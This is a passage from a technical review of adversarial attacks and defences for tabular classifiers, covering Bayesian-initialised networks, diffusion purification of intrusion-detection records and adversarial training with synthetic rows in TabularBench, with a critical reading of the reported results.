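Some of the high scores may also come from classifiers that hardly use their input. One version of D1-Layer had the same robust accuracy, to two decimal places, under all three attacks on 18 of the 24 datasets. It scored 49% on the letter-recognition data, where the undefended network classified 99% of unaltered records correctly. It scored 76% on Adult, where roughly the same share of people earn below the threshold. A network that gave every record the same answer would produce figures like these, and no attack could change its predictions. Yet this version's averages of 65% to 69% were well above D2A3N's. The version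 in the table was only three points better. The paper's tables report clean accuracy only for the undefended network.

D2-Layer has a further problem in a setting such as lending. An applicant's income bin depends on the other applicants in the batch, so someone could move their own application into a higher bin by submitting many fake low-income ones.

Randomising the bins is one way to avoid relying on chosen attacks. *Certified adversarial robustness via randomized discretization* describes a defence of this kind with a proven lower bound on accuracy, which holds however the attacker chooses the change. For example, if the lender adds a random amount between −7,500 and 7,500 to each income before binning it, an income of 44,900 lands above the 45,000 edge 49.3% of the time, and an income of 45,100 lands above it 50.7% of the time. Overstating the income by 200 therefore slightly raises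 the chance of landing in a higher bin instead of guaranteeing it.

### Naive Bayes as a logistic model

Once every field is discrete, a simple generative classifier has the same form as a logistic model, and gD2A3 relies on this. Naive Bayes assumes that the fields are independent of one another within each class. It estimates how common each value is in each class, then applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(y\mid x)\propto P(y)\prod_j P(x_j\mid y)$$

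For two classes, dividing one probability by the other and taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{P(1\mid x)}{P(0\mid x)}=\log\frac{P(1)}{P(0)}+\sum_j\log\frac{P(x_j\mid 1)}{P(x_j\mid 0)}$$

With one-hot inputs, exactly one value is active in each field. The right-hand side is therefore a constant plus one weight per field, which is the score of a logistic model. The weight for value $v$ of field $j$ is

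$$w_{jv}=\log\frac{P(x_j=v\mid 1)}{P(x_j=v\mid 0)}$$

Suppose 80% of a lender's past customers repaid, so the constant is $\ln(0.8/0.2)=1.39$. The lender looks at two fields, income and housing:

| Value | Share of repayers | Share of defaulters | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income under 45,000 | 20% | 50% | −0.92 |
| Income 45,000 to 60,000 | 50% | 40% | 0.22 |
| Income above 60,000 | 30% | 10% | 1.10 |
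| Rents | 40% | 70% | −0.56 |
| Owns | 60% | 30% | 0.69 |

A tenant who earns 44,900 scores $1.39-0.92-0.56=-0.09$, which means a 48% probability of repayment. Multiplying the original probabilities gives the same answer. The products are $0.8\times0.2\times0.4=0.064$ for repayment and $0.2\times0.5\times0.7=0.070$ for default, and 0.064 is 48% of the total. If the tenant claims to earn 45,100, which is across a bin edge, the score rises to 1.05 and the probability to 74%, so a generative model is no safer there than any other model.

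Logistic regression has the same form as naive Bayes but usually ends up with different weights, because it chooses all the weights together to predict the label, while naive Bayes estimates each field separately. If a table lists both monthly and annual income, naive Bayes counts the same evidence twice. Logistic regression can divide the weight between the two columns, but it may also give related fields large weights of opposite sign, which an attacker can exploit by changing only one of the fields.

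### Letting one field depend on another

Zhou and Zaidi use a type of Bayesian network called KDB, for k-dependence Bayes, in which each field depends on the class and on up to $k$ other fields. Setting $k=0$ gives naive Bayes. With $k=1$, housing could depend on income, and the weight for renting then has a different value in each income bin:

$$w_{\text{rents},\,u}=\log\frac{P(\text{rents}\mid \text{income}=u,\,1)}{P(\text{rents}\mid \text{income}=u,\,0)}$$

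Suppose 60% of low-income repayers and 80% of low-income defaulters rent, while the figures in the middle income bin are 40% and 60%. These are consistent with the overall shares in the table. Renting is common among people with low incomes, so it now counts less against the tenant. The probability of repayment rises from 48% to 55%, and the lender approves the honest application. Claiming to earn 45,100 would raise the probability to 77%, a slightly smaller jump than under naive Bayes.

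The drawback is a larger input layer. Two fields with five bins each need ten inputs under naive Bayes, but 25 if every combination of their values has its own weight. Zhou and Zaidi note that fitting a KDB with $k=0$ or $k=1$ takes negligible time compared with training the neural network.

### What the starting weights and the penalty can do

A logistic model is a neural network with no hidden layers, so the log-probabilities can also serve as the starting weights where the coded fields enter a deeper network. gD2A3 then trains the network in the usual way, with an L2 penalty on the input layer's weights $W$:

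$$\text{Loss}=L(f(x),y)+\lambda\|W\|_2^2$$

A plain logistic model with this penalty has only one best set of weights, and training reaches it from any starting point given enough time. Starting from the Bayesian values could then only shorten training, which is how Zaidi and others had earlier used naive Bayes. A deep network can reach different solutions from different starting points, so the initialisation might affect the result. But the penalty pulls the weights towards zero rather than their Bayesian values, and the trained network may differ greatly from the Bayesian network it started from.

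The penalty has a more direct link to robustness. In the naive Bayes example, moving from the low to the middle income bin raises the score by 1.14, and smaller weights would reduce that increase. However, halving every weight and the constant would leave all decisions the same, because the score would keep its sign. The penalty helps only if it changes the relative sizes of the weights. For example, if two fields carry the same information, weights of 0.5 on each incur half the penalty of a weight of 1 on one of them, so the network learns to use both. An attacker who can change only one of the fields then has half the effect on the score.

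A penalty that covers only the input layer can also fail to make a deep network harder to attack. D2A3 uses ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. With these units, halving the input layer's weights and constants and doubling the next layer's weights does not change the network's outputs. The penalty falls, but the network is as easy to attack as before.

### The claim that gD2A3 beats D2A3

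In the abstract, Zhou and Zaidi claim better results than D2A3 on a variety of datasets against "two major adversarial attacks". The abstract doesn't name the attacks, give the size of the gain, or separate the effect of the initialisation from that of the penalty. The paper's references include DeepFool and LowProFool but not BPDA. If those were the two attacks, and they ignored the coding as they appear to have done with D2A3, the comparison is weak evidence of which defence is more robust. LowProFool and DeepFool changed only about 3% of D2A3's predictions, so MDL bins had hardly any room to improve on it.

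A stronger test would not be difficult. An attacker could calculate how much each change of bin would raise the finished network's score, divide that by the size of the lie needed to reach the bin, and try the changes with the highest ratios first. Because the bins interact in a deep network, the attacker would need to recalculate after each change or try combinations of changes.

MoEvA2 could also test the same system. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* argues that its combination of gradient attack and search should be the minimum test for any new tabular defence. The paper appeared in 2024, too late for D2A3 or gD2A3, but BPDA and label-only query attacks were already available.

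### Generative classifiers for tables

gD2A3 starts from a broader claim, that generative classifiers are more robust than ordinary ones. A generative classifier learns what the records in each class look like, then picks the class under which a new record is most probable. There is a plausible reason to expect this to help: the model has to account for every field, whereas an ordinary classifier can rely on a few convenient ones. Still, the attacker only has to make the record more probable under the wrong class than under the right one. The record can be very improbable under both, because Bayes' rule compares the classes and ignores how unusual the record is overall.

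The early evidence for the claim came from tests on images of handwritten digits and a two-class version of CIFAR-10. For all ten CIFAR-10 classes, the researchers combined the generative classifier with features from an ordinary network. Many of these models also use a neural network to infer latent codes, which gives an attacker another target. Even if the claim is true, it may not apply to gD2A3, which is an ordinary classifier by the end of training.

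Newer generative models can classify table rows without this conversion. d'Hondt, Kwolek and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data*, turned the diffusion models TabDiff and TabSyn into classifiers. For each possible class $c$, they enter $c$ in the record's label column, add noise, and measure how badly the model predicts that noise:

$$L_c(x)=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\|\epsilon_\theta(z_s,\tau_s)-\epsilon_s\|^2$$

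Here $z_s$ is the noisy record, $\tau_s$ the noise level and $\epsilon_s$ the noise. The loss is an average over 250 draws, which are the same for every class. A lower loss means the record fits the class better. TabDiff's loss for a categorical field instead measures how well the model recovers a hidden value, and its result must also account for how common each class is.

They compared these models with other joint classifiers and generators on 29 datasets. One of the others was a probabilistic circuit, which learns a tree of dependencies between fields and calculates exact class probabilities from it, making it the closest to gD2A3's Bayesian network. The circuit was the best joint model at the smallest computing budgets, while TabICL, a network pre-trained on many synthetic tables, was best at larger ones.

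The study measured accuracy, calibration and the realism of generated rows, but not adversarial robustness. It mentioned robustness only as a benefit that earlier work, mostly on images, had reported for energy-based models. A fair attack on the diffusion classifiers would have to include the loss for every class, and would also have to use EOT if the noise draws changed between queries.

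## Diffusion purification of network traffic records

In *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification for Intrusion Detection* (2024), Merzouk, Beurier and colleagues built a purifier for network traffic that follows the design of DiffPure. They knew of no earlier attempt in intrusion detection. They presented the work at DBSec, a data-security conference, in June 2025. The classifier that receives the purified traffic labels it benign or malicious and needs no retraining.

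### Adding noise and removing it

The forward process shrinks a record slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise, over and over. With $\beta_t$ as the variance of the noise at step $t$ and $\epsilon_t$ as a fresh random draw,

$$x_t=\sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1}+\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\epsilon_t$$

Sums of Gaussian draws are also Gaussian, so a single calculation gives the result of all $t$ steps:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\qquad \bar\alpha_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}(1-\beta_i)$$

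During training, the network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives $x_t$ and $t$ and learns to predict the noise $\epsilon$. The reverse process then subtracts part of the predicted noise at each step:

$$x_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\left(x_t-\frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right)+\sigma_t z$$

Here $z$ is new random noise and $\sigma_t$ sets its size. A purifier runs only $t$ steps forward and then $t$ steps back.

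As with DiffPure, the defender has to add enough noise to mask the attacker's change without erasing too much of the record. Merzouk and colleagues define the best stopping step $t^*$ as the one that gives the highest accuracy on adversarial records.

### Accuracy before and after 44 steps

The experiments used two public datasets: NSL-KDD, an old but still common benchmark, and the more recent UNSW-NB15. The purifier had ten hidden layers of 960 units. The standard set-up used 1,000 noise steps, with $\beta$ increasing linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. Merzouk and colleagues measured the classifier's accuracy after each possible number of steps and averaged the results over ten randomly initialised runs.

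Their main test used FGSM with $\varepsilon=0.03$:

| | Accuracy on unaltered records | Accuracy on attacked records |
|---|---|---|
| No purification | 86% | 2% |
| 44 steps forward and back | 80% | 78% |

Purification recovered 76 of the 84 points of accuracy that the attack had removed, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered records by six points. After about 90 steps, accuracies on attacked and unaltered records were within a point of each other, and both kept falling as the noise erased the differences between benign and malicious traffic.

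The paper doesn't name the dataset for these figures, but it is probably UNSW-NB15. In a related experiment with the same schedule, the best stopping step was 46 on UNSW-NB15 and 54 on NSL-KDD, and 46 is much closer to the 44 in these figures. The accuracy doesn't distinguish the two datasets, because the best results against FGSM were 77.9% on UNSW-NB15 and 78.4% on NSL-KDD, which both round to 78%.

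### Does the noise hide the attack?

Merzouk and colleagues attribute the recovery to the noise diluting the attacker's change. Under the standard schedule, the first 44 values of $\beta$ add up to 0.0232, so $\bar\alpha_{44}$ is about $e^{-0.0232}=0.977$. After 44 steps, the noise has a variance of 0.023 and a standard deviation of 0.15, while the record keeps 99% of its original scale.

A change of 0.03 in one field is only a fifth of that standard deviation, so the noise hides it well. But FGSM changes every input in a harmful direction. In earlier experiments on the same two datasets, reported in *A Landscape of Adversarial Threats to Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection* (Merzouk, 2024), it altered an average of 196 inputs on UNSW-NB15 and 121 on NSL-KDD. If the purification study encoded its records in the same way, with fields scaled from 0 to 1, the total change on UNSW-NB15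 had an L2 norm of $0.03\times\sqrt{196}=0.42$.

The noise is larger in total, but it points in a random direction, so its standard deviation along the attacker's direction is still only 0.15. The table compares three changes with the noise at step 44. The last column assumes an observer who has the noisy record, knows the two versions it could have come from, and guesses which one it came from.

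| Attacker's change | L2 size | Size relative to the noise | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One field by 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.2 standard deviations | 54% |
| 196 inputs by 0.03 each | 0.42 | 2.7 standard deviations | 91% |
| One category switched for another | 1.41 | 9.2 standard deviations | Over 99.99% |

The noise alone doesn't hide the FGSM attack, so most of the repair must come from the denoising network, which has learned what genuine records look like.

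Most of FGSM's changes are easy to remove. Merzouk's correlation map for UNSW-NB15 covers 37 numerical fields, so at least 159 of the 196 altered inputs were yes/no values or one-hot categories. A step of 0.03 leaves these at values such as 0.03 or 0.97, and rounding would undo all 159 changes without altering any genuine records. Only the changes to the numerical fields would remain, with an L2 size of 0.18. The preprint doesn't compare the purifier with rounding, so it is unclear how much of the recovery from 2% to 78% needed a diffusion model.

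Switching a category replaces one valid value with another, so rounding can't remove the change, and the noise at step 44 hardly obscures it. The noise would need about 150 steps to cover a switched category as well as it covers the FGSM change at step 44, and by then it would also have erased much more of the numerical data. At step 44, the network could still correct a category that clashed with the rest of the record, but it would have to override a value that was still clearly visible.

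### How much noise is best?

Merzouk and colleagues also propose a rule for choosing the amount of noise. With the standard schedule, attacked records were classified best when the noise variance was between 0.012 and 0.036, depending on the dataset and on whether the model had 100 or 1,000 steps in total. They conclude that the best variance approaches $\varepsilon$, which was 0.03.

This rule compares a variance, which is a squared distance, with $\varepsilon$, which is a plain distance, so the match depends on the units. If every field ran from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the same attack would have an $\varepsilon$ of 0.3, but the same noise would have a variance of about 3. The standard deviation of the noise, which is in the same units as $\varepsilon$, was four to six times as large as $\varepsilon$.

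Merzouk and colleagues' best results don't fit the rule either. With $\beta$ fixed at 0.0001 for all 1,000 steps, accuracy on attacked records rose to 81% on UNSW-NB15 after 43 steps and 78.5% on NSL-KDD after 23. The noise variance at those points was 0.0043 and 0.0023, far below 0.03. They suggest that smaller steps are easier for the network to reverse. The noise levels used in training probably matter too. With the standard schedule, about 95% of training is on noise levels that the purifier never reaches. With the constant schedule, the variance never exceeds 0.095, so all the training is on fairly light noise. A model trained this way couldn't generate records from scratch, but purification doesn't require that.

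Larger attacks needed more steps and ended with lower accuracy, which supports a weaker version of the rule. As $\varepsilon$ rose from 0.01 to 0.05, the best accuracy fell from 79.8% to 76.3% on UNSW-NB15 and from 79.5% to 77.5% on NSL-KDD.

### Four other attacks

The purifier also faced BIM, DeepFool, the L2 version of C&W, and the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), which changes a few influential inputs. These are the highest accuracies it reached on attacked records, with the standard deviation over ten runs:

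| Attack | UNSW-NB15 | NSL-KDD |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 81.3% ± 0.6 | 80.4% ± 0.4 |
| JSMA | 80.2% ± 0.5 | 79.8% ± 0.5 |
| BIM | 78.2% ± 0.5 | 78.4% ± 0.5 |
| FGSM | 77.9% ± 0.5 | 78.4% ± 0.5 |
| C&W | 73.9% ± 2 | 75.8% ± 0.8 |

The results are similar across attacks, which supports the claim that the purifier isn't tied to one attack method. They also slightly overstate performance, because each figure uses the stopping step that worked best against that attack on the test records. On UNSW-NB15, the best step was 17 for C&W and 46 for FGSM. A defender has to choose one setting without knowing which attack to expect, and would do somewhat worse than the table shows on at least some attacks.

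BIM was no harder to purify than FGSM, even though it took 100 small steps and FGSM took one. This would be expected if neither attack accounted for the purifier, because the extra steps strengthen the attack on the undefended classifier but don't help the change survive denoising.

### An attacker who ignores the purifier

Merzouk and colleagues attacked only the classifier in every experiment, then ran the purifier on the finished records. They cite DiffAttack, which targets diffusion purifiers for images, but leave adapting to newer attacks for future work. Their results therefore correspond to the weakest tests of DiffPure, whose robust accuracy on images fell sharply once researchers attacked the purifier and classifier together using better gradients.

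Computing exact gradients would take little memory here. Storing the output of every unit for 44 steps through ten layers of 960 units takes about 420,000 numbers, or 1.7 megabytes per record, so an attacker could attack many records at once on a laptop.

The attacks also ignored validity rules. Merzouk and colleagues let them change every field and call this the worst case. It is the worst case for the classifier, but perhaps not for the purifier, which can use the signs of an impossible record to repair it. In the earlier experiments, Merzouk checked the records made by the same attack methods:

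- With FGSM, BIM and DeepFool, every record on both datasets had a value outside its normal range, a fraction in a yes/no field, and more than one active category in the same field. One DeepFool record had −200 megabytes of received data.
- C&W changed only 14 to 16 inputs on average and never activated two categories in one field. Even so, over 99% of its records had an out-of-range value, and almost all had a fraction in a yes/no field.
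- JSMA changed about two inputs. It left yes/no fields with fractions in 32% of records on NSL-KDD and 68% on UNSW-NB15.

Most of this traffic could not occur on a real network. C&W, the hardest attack to purify, broke fewer category rules than FGSM, BIM or DeepFool, which fits the idea that impossible values help the purifier. But JSMA also changed few inputs and was easy to purify, so the pattern isn't clear. Testing records from an attack that obeys validity rules, such as MoEvA2, would settle whether impossible values help, because those records contain no fractions for the purifier to correct.

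### Noise for categories

Gaussian noise doesn't suit categorical features, so newer diffusion models for tables handle those features differently. d'Hondt and colleagues describe three of these models. None was designed for purification, so what follows about using them that way is a prediction.

TabDDPM adds Gaussian noise to numerical fields, but at each step it gives every category a small chance of being redrawn at random. If the field has $K$ possible values and follows the same schedule as the numbers, the chance that it still shows the original category after $t$ steps is

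$$\bar\alpha_t+\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{K}$$

At step 44, the process would have redrawn only about 2.3% of categories, so a category that the attacker had switched would almost always enter the denoising network unchanged.

TabDiff masks categories instead of redrawing them, and the network predicts each masked value from the rest of the record. It also learns a separate noise schedule for each field. A purifier built on it could mask categories much more often than it disturbed the numbers, which a single Gaussian schedule can't do. If it masked each category half the time, it would have an even chance of removing a false one, but it would also hide half of the true ones. If the network then guessed masked values correctly 90% of the time, 5% of true categories would come out wrong. With three such fields per record, as in UNSW-NB15, about 14% of genuine records would end up with at least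 one wrong category.

TabSyn uses a VAE to turn the whole row into a latent code, then adds noise to the code. The size of a category change depends on the encoder instead of being fixed at 1.41, and the decoder always returns one category per field. But noise in the code affects every field at once, including those the attacker did not change. The VAE would also add errors, as it did in the latent attack on German Credit, where encoding and decoding alone altered about a quarter of the categories.

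All three would eliminate fractional categories, but rounding does too, so this benefit is smaller than it sounds. None of these noise processes forces the fields to be consistent with one another, so a purified record may break validity rules, as other generated records often do. Liu, Tayeen and colleagues (2026) add in *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* that realistic synthetic traffic must also preserve what made an attack work.

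### Speed, and evidence from sensors

A purifier also has to process records as fast as they arrive. For records with 196 inputs, the denoising network has about 8.7 million weights and runs 44 times per record, which takes roughly 280 times as much arithmetic as the classifier. RePO+ also makes 100 passes per record, but it can run them in parallel, whereas each denoising step has to wait for the one before. Merzouk and colleagues don't report running times, but they name the amount of computation as a main obstacle to checking traffic in real time.

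Purification needed far fewer steps in two studies of sensor data. Both used time series, in which neighbouring readings tend to be similar. A denoiser can exploit that smoothness, but most tables have no comparable structure, so the results are only indirect evidence for tabular records.

Cheng, Yamashita and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Purification for Data-Driven Power System Event Classifiers with Diffusion Models*, purified readings from the western US electricity grid. Each of their 2,468 samples covers 12 seconds of readings from 41 sensors, and a classifier labels it as normal operation or one of three kinds of disturbance. The purifier adds noise in four steps and removes it in three. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both missed events and false alarms.

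| Purifier | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 51.3% | 38.1% | 51.2% | 8.5% |
| Singular value decomposition | 95.0% | 82.6% | 83.8% | 92.9% | 80.1% |
| Event decomposition | 96.7% | 63.2% | 58.0% | 96.2% | 38.2% |
| Diffusion | 96.1% | 92.7% | 92.8% | 95.0% | 91.4% |

Performance on unaltered data fell by only 0.6 points, compared with six for network records. Singular value decomposition, which keeps just the dominant patterns in the readings, provided much of the same protection without a generative model.

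Cheng and colleagues also prove that the distance between an original sample and its attacked version shrinks as noise is added, provided that both receive the same noise. The proof is correct but provides little evidence of robustness. The distance shrinks only because the forward process multiplies every sample by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, which is about 0.997 with their settings. This reduces the distance by 0.3%, but it also reduces the genuine differences between events by the same proportion. A second theorem covers the denoising steps, but it requires the assumption that the network's error changes little between the two versions.

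The purifier took 18 milliseconds per measurement with 40 sensors. With 160 sensors it took 34 milliseconds, slightly longer than the 33 milliseconds between sensor readings.

Researchers at the University of Patras used a single denoising step to protect quality control on a line that heats and forms steel bars. As they describe in *A Physics-Aware Latent Diffusion Framework for Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), they pair the purifier with a digital twin, a software model of the process that sets limits on, for example, how fast a temperature can change. Each violated limit adds to a penalty, and the purifier moves its latent code $z$ to reduce the total:

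$$z\leftarrow z-\lambda\nabla_z\left(r^\top W r\right)$$

Here $r$ lists the sizes of the violations, $W$ holds their weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The violations have the same form as the penalties in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, which the attacker uses to keep records valid. A purifier for tables could borrow the idea, for instance by adjusting the instalment to match after it changes a loan amount.

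The method raised accuracy on attacked data from 61.0% to 81.5%, and accuracy on clean data was about 93%. It added a delay of 193 milliseconds, which is harmless on a line that makes one bar every 45 seconds. The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because about 91% of the bars had no defect, so a system that approved every bar would have been right that often with or without an attack.

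In both studies, the attacker knew the classifier but did not attack through the purifier. The Patras researchers acknowledge that purifiers remain vulnerable to attacks made through them.

### The cost to genuine records

A loss of six points on unaltered records may sound like a fair price for 76 points on attacked ones. But a purifier in front of the classifier processes every record, and nearly all of them are genuine. If a share $p$ of records is adversarial, purification raises overall accuracy only when

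$$0.76\,p>0.06\,(1-p)$$

which means that $p$ has to exceed 7.3%. In the earlier example of a million records a day, 100 of them adversarial, the purifier would correct 76 answers and spoil about 60,000. A missed intrusion usually costs more than a false alarm, but here it would have to cost about 800 times as much as an ordinary error to make the exchange worthwhile.

The defender could purify only the records that a detector flags. That would leave most genuine traffic unaltered, but any adversarial record the detector missed would reach the unprotected classifier, which was right only 2% of the time under FGSM.

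The damage to genuine records comes from the same mechanism as the repair. Suppose the other fields predict a value $m$ for some field, with a typical error of $s$, and the errors follow a normal distribution. If the record says $x$, an ideal purifier returns on average

$$\hat{x}=m+\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}\,(x-m),\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}$$

At step 44, $\sigma^2$ is 0.0235. With $s=0.1$, the fraction is 0.30, so an attacker's change of 0.03 shrinks to 0.009. But the purifier also alters genuine records. If a genuine connection has a packet rate of 0.50 and its other fields predict 0.30, the purifier returns 0.36 on average. This changes the true value by 0.14, almost five times the 0.03 allowed to the attacker.

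Rescaling can make this worse. If connection durations of 0 to 60 seconds are rescaled to between 0 and 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 amounts to nine seconds, while most connections might last less than one. The noise would obscure the difference between a connection of 0.1 seconds and one of three seconds, and the purifier would have to reconstruct the duration from other fields. A logarithmic scale would reduce the problem by spreading out the small values.

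*Behavior intent modeling of network traffic adversarial examples* (2025) argues that preprocessing defences in general tend to alter features that matter for classification, such as packet rates, and so harm results on normal records. In intrusion detection, an unusual rate is often the evidence of an attack, so a purifier that pulls it back towards a typical value may make an intrusion with no adversarial changes look benign.

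Average accuracy can hide a failure to detect rare intrusions. If one kind of intrusion makes up 0.5% of the records and the purifier erases every sign of it, accuracy falls by only half a point. The 80% accuracy that Merzouk and colleagues report for unaltered records doesn't separate missed intrusions from false alarms, or common intrusions from rare ones. Detection rates for each kind of intrusion, before and after purification, would show whether the six-point loss in accuracy came mostly from the records that matter most.

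Small tables add to the risk. Li and colleagues list limited data among the main difficulties in training generative models on tables, and a denoising network with millions of weights could memorise a dataset as small as German Credit, which has 1,000 records. It might then change a new applicant's record to look more like that of the most similar past customer. The grid purifier was trained on only about 1,500 samples, but each held some 59,000 closely related readings. A loan application has perhaps 20 fields, and if one is unusual but true, the others may contain too little information for the purifier to preserve it.

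## Adversarial training with synthetic records in TabularBench

A defender can avoid a purifier's harm to genuine records by using the generative model only during training. The defender trains the classifier on extra rows generated by the model, then discards the model.

Because there is no purifier or detector to evade, a strong attack on the classifier tests the whole system, provided the attack includes a search that doesn't rely on gradients.

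### Training against the worst allowed change

Adversarial training minimises the highest loss an attacker could cause on each record within the budget. For a logistic model with an L∞ budget, that loss has an exact formula. Each field $j$ that the applicant can change moves the score $z$ by up to $\varepsilon|w_j|$, so the loss for someone who would default is

$$\log\Big(1+e^{\,z+\varepsilon\sum_j|w_j|}\Big)$$

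In the earlier example of a lender with five fields, the absolute values of the weights sum to 10 and the applicant scored −0.15. With $\varepsilon=0.02$, the worst-case score is 0.05, so the altered application is approved. Ordinary training counts the applicant as correctly rejected, while adversarial training keeps adjusting the weights until the altered application is also rejected.

Suppose the lender now verifies income and debt, so the applicant can lie only about the other three fields. Their weights add up to 4.5, and the worst-case score is −0.06. Training can therefore lower the loss by making the model rely more on fields that attackers can't change.

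A neural network has no such formula, so for each batch of training records, the defender runs an attack on the current network and then updates the network on the altered records.

### Adding the generator's rows

TabularBench, which Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) present in *Tabular Bench*, adds synthetic records to this process as follows:

1. Train a generator on the real training rows, and produce 100 times as many synthetic rows as the dataset contains. For the phishing dataset URL, this makes 1,143,000.
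2. Pair each batch of real rows with an equal number of synthetic ones.
3. Attack a random half of the real rows and half of the synthetic rows.
4. Update the classifier.
5. Test the finished classifier on real records only.

If the altered rows replace their originals, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\frac12D+\frac12G}\Big[\tfrac12L(\theta,x,y)+\tfrac12\max_\delta L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

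where $D$ is the real data and $G$ is the generator's distribution. The extra rows could help because the classifier has to be right in a whole neighbourhood around each record, and a limited set of real rows leaves large gaps. But a synthetic row with the wrong label teaches the classifier the wrong answer for a whole neighbourhood.

The benchmark uses five generators. Four, WGAN, TableGAN, CTGAN and TVAE, are the models that Dyrmishi and colleagues trained to attack classifiers. TableGAN includes a classifier that learns how the label relates to the other fields, and CTGAN generates rows for a chosen category so that training covers rare categories adequately. The fifth generator, GOGGLE, learns a graph of which fields depend on which.

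The sixth method, CutMix, involves no learning. It builds a new row from two real rows of the same class, taking a random half of the fields from each. The new row can break validity rules. If one borrower owes 10,800 in 36 instalments of 300 and another owes 7,200 in 36 instalments of 200, CutMix may produce a loan of 10,800 with 36 instalments of 200, which add up to only 7,200.

### The effect of adversarial training alone

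TabularBench uses the four datasets and five architectures from the CAA experiments, and adds a malware dataset of 17,584 files with 24,222 fields. It trains each architecture both normally and adversarially. The detailed results for the original four datasets cover 270 models. Even without a defence, the malware models were at least 93% accurate under attack.

The attack, CAA, combines a gradient attack with a genetic search and again has an L2 budget of 0.5. Accuracy again covers only the class an attacker would want to escape.

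Adversarial training without synthetic rows often raised robust accuracy substantially. On the loan dataset LCLD, it rose from 7.9% to 70.3% for TabTransformer and from zero to 63.0% for RLN. STG's fell from 53.6% to 12.1%, mainly because the retrained network recognised only 15.6% of bad loans even without an attack. Simonetto and colleagues' figures therefore contradict their statement that adversarial training improved robust accuracy in every case.

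TabularBench leaves out other kinds of defence on the grounds that attackers who know about them have defeated them all. This claim is too strong, because DiffPure kept about 42% robust accuracy on small photographs against attacks using exact gradients.

### One case where synthetic rows help and one where they don't

The table shows VIME on LCLD, where synthetic rows from TVAE made a large difference, and STG on URL, where CutMix did harm. The last column gives the share of good loans rejected or legitimate URLs flagged without an attack, calculated from the published precision and recall.

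| Model and data | Training | Synthetic rows | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIME, LCLD | Ordinary | None | 67.0% | 2.4% | 36% |
| VIME, LCLD | Ordinary | TVAE | 66.8% | 0.7% | 35% |
| VIME, LCLD | Adversarial | None | 65.5% | 10.4% | 35% |
| VIME, LCLD | Adversarial | TVAE | 67.8% | 66.1% | 39% |
| STG, URL | Ordinary | None | 93.3% | 58.0% | 9% |
| STG, URL | Ordinary | CutMix | 79.4% | 39.7% | 7% |
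| STG, URL | Adversarial | None | 94.3% | 90.0% | 22% |
| STG, URL | Adversarial | CutMix | 75.5% | 42.7% | 8% |

For VIME, TVAE's rows alone did not help and adversarial training alone helped little, but combining them stopped nearly all attacks, with a few more false alarms. For adversarially trained STG, every kind of synthetic row lowered robust accuracy, CutMix the most and GOGGLE the least, to 85.6%. With ordinary training, however, GOGGLE's rows raised STG's robust accuracy from 58.0% to 74.5%, and rows from CTGAN and WGAN also helped.

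### High scores from flagging too much

Accuracy on one class is a seriously flawed measure of robustness, because a classifier that puts every record in that class scores 100% and no attack can change its answers. On WIDS, the intensive-care dataset, several TabNet models predicted that every patient would die and so scored 100% under attack.

Adding CTGAN's rows raised the robust accuracy of adversarially trained STG on LCLD from 12.1% to 81.2%, but it also raised the share of good borrowers the model would reject from 6% to 58%. The model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random bad loan as riskier than a random good one, barely changed, from 0.68 to 0.70, so most of the apparent gain came from rejecting more borrowers.

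The public leaderboard has the same problem. One screenshot shows the STG models for the botnet dataset CTU, sorted by robust accuracy. The top entry, which uses adversarial training and TVAE, has a robust accuracy of 98.3%, but only 1.3% of its alarms are real. The STG model with no defence has a robust accuracy of 95.3%, and 98% of its alarms are real.

This also affects one of the benchmark's general findings. Simonetto and colleagues report that clean and robust accuracy correlate much more strongly after adversarial training, with the correlation on LCLD rising from 0.15 to 0.76. Both accuracies are measured on the same class, so a model that flags more records will tend to score higher on both. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect how readily each model flags records.

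### Does CutMix beat the generators?

The main conclusion about synthetic rows is that no method works best everywhere. These are the robust accuracies of two adversarially trained architectures:

| Synthetic rows | TabTransformer, URL | RLN, URL | TabTransformer, LCLD | RLN, LCLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 56.2% | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| CutMix | 40.3% | 60.8% | 71.0% | 47.0% |
| CTGAN | 66.0% | 62.5% | 78.5% | 54.3% |
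| GOGGLE | 54.1% | 66.1% | 60.5% | 32.0% |
| TVAE | 61.2% | 59.8% | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| WGAN | 56.9% | 54.7% | 62.8% | 40.2% |
| TableGAN | 40.9% | 55.5% | 56.4% | 47.9% |

GOGGLE was the best generator for RLN on URL but the worst for RLN on LCLD, so the best generator for a given architecture can change with the dataset.

Simonetto and colleagues also say that CutMix was the best method in 7 of 20 combinations of dataset and architecture. In the detailed results, CutMix with adversarial training doesn't have the highest robust accuracy in any of the 20, so the count may be based on another measure. The results do support the weaker claim that CutMix can beat more complex methods. For TabTransformer on LCLD, it beat four of the five generators. CTGAN scored higher, but the model trained with CTGAN records would reject 54% of good borrowers, compared with 44% for CutMix.

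Even the finding that the best method depends on the task is tentative. The benchmark reports averages over five random seeds, but clean accuracy doesn't vary across them for any model, so each model was apparently trained once and attacked five times. If so, each figure describes a single trained network, and some differences between generators may be due to chance.

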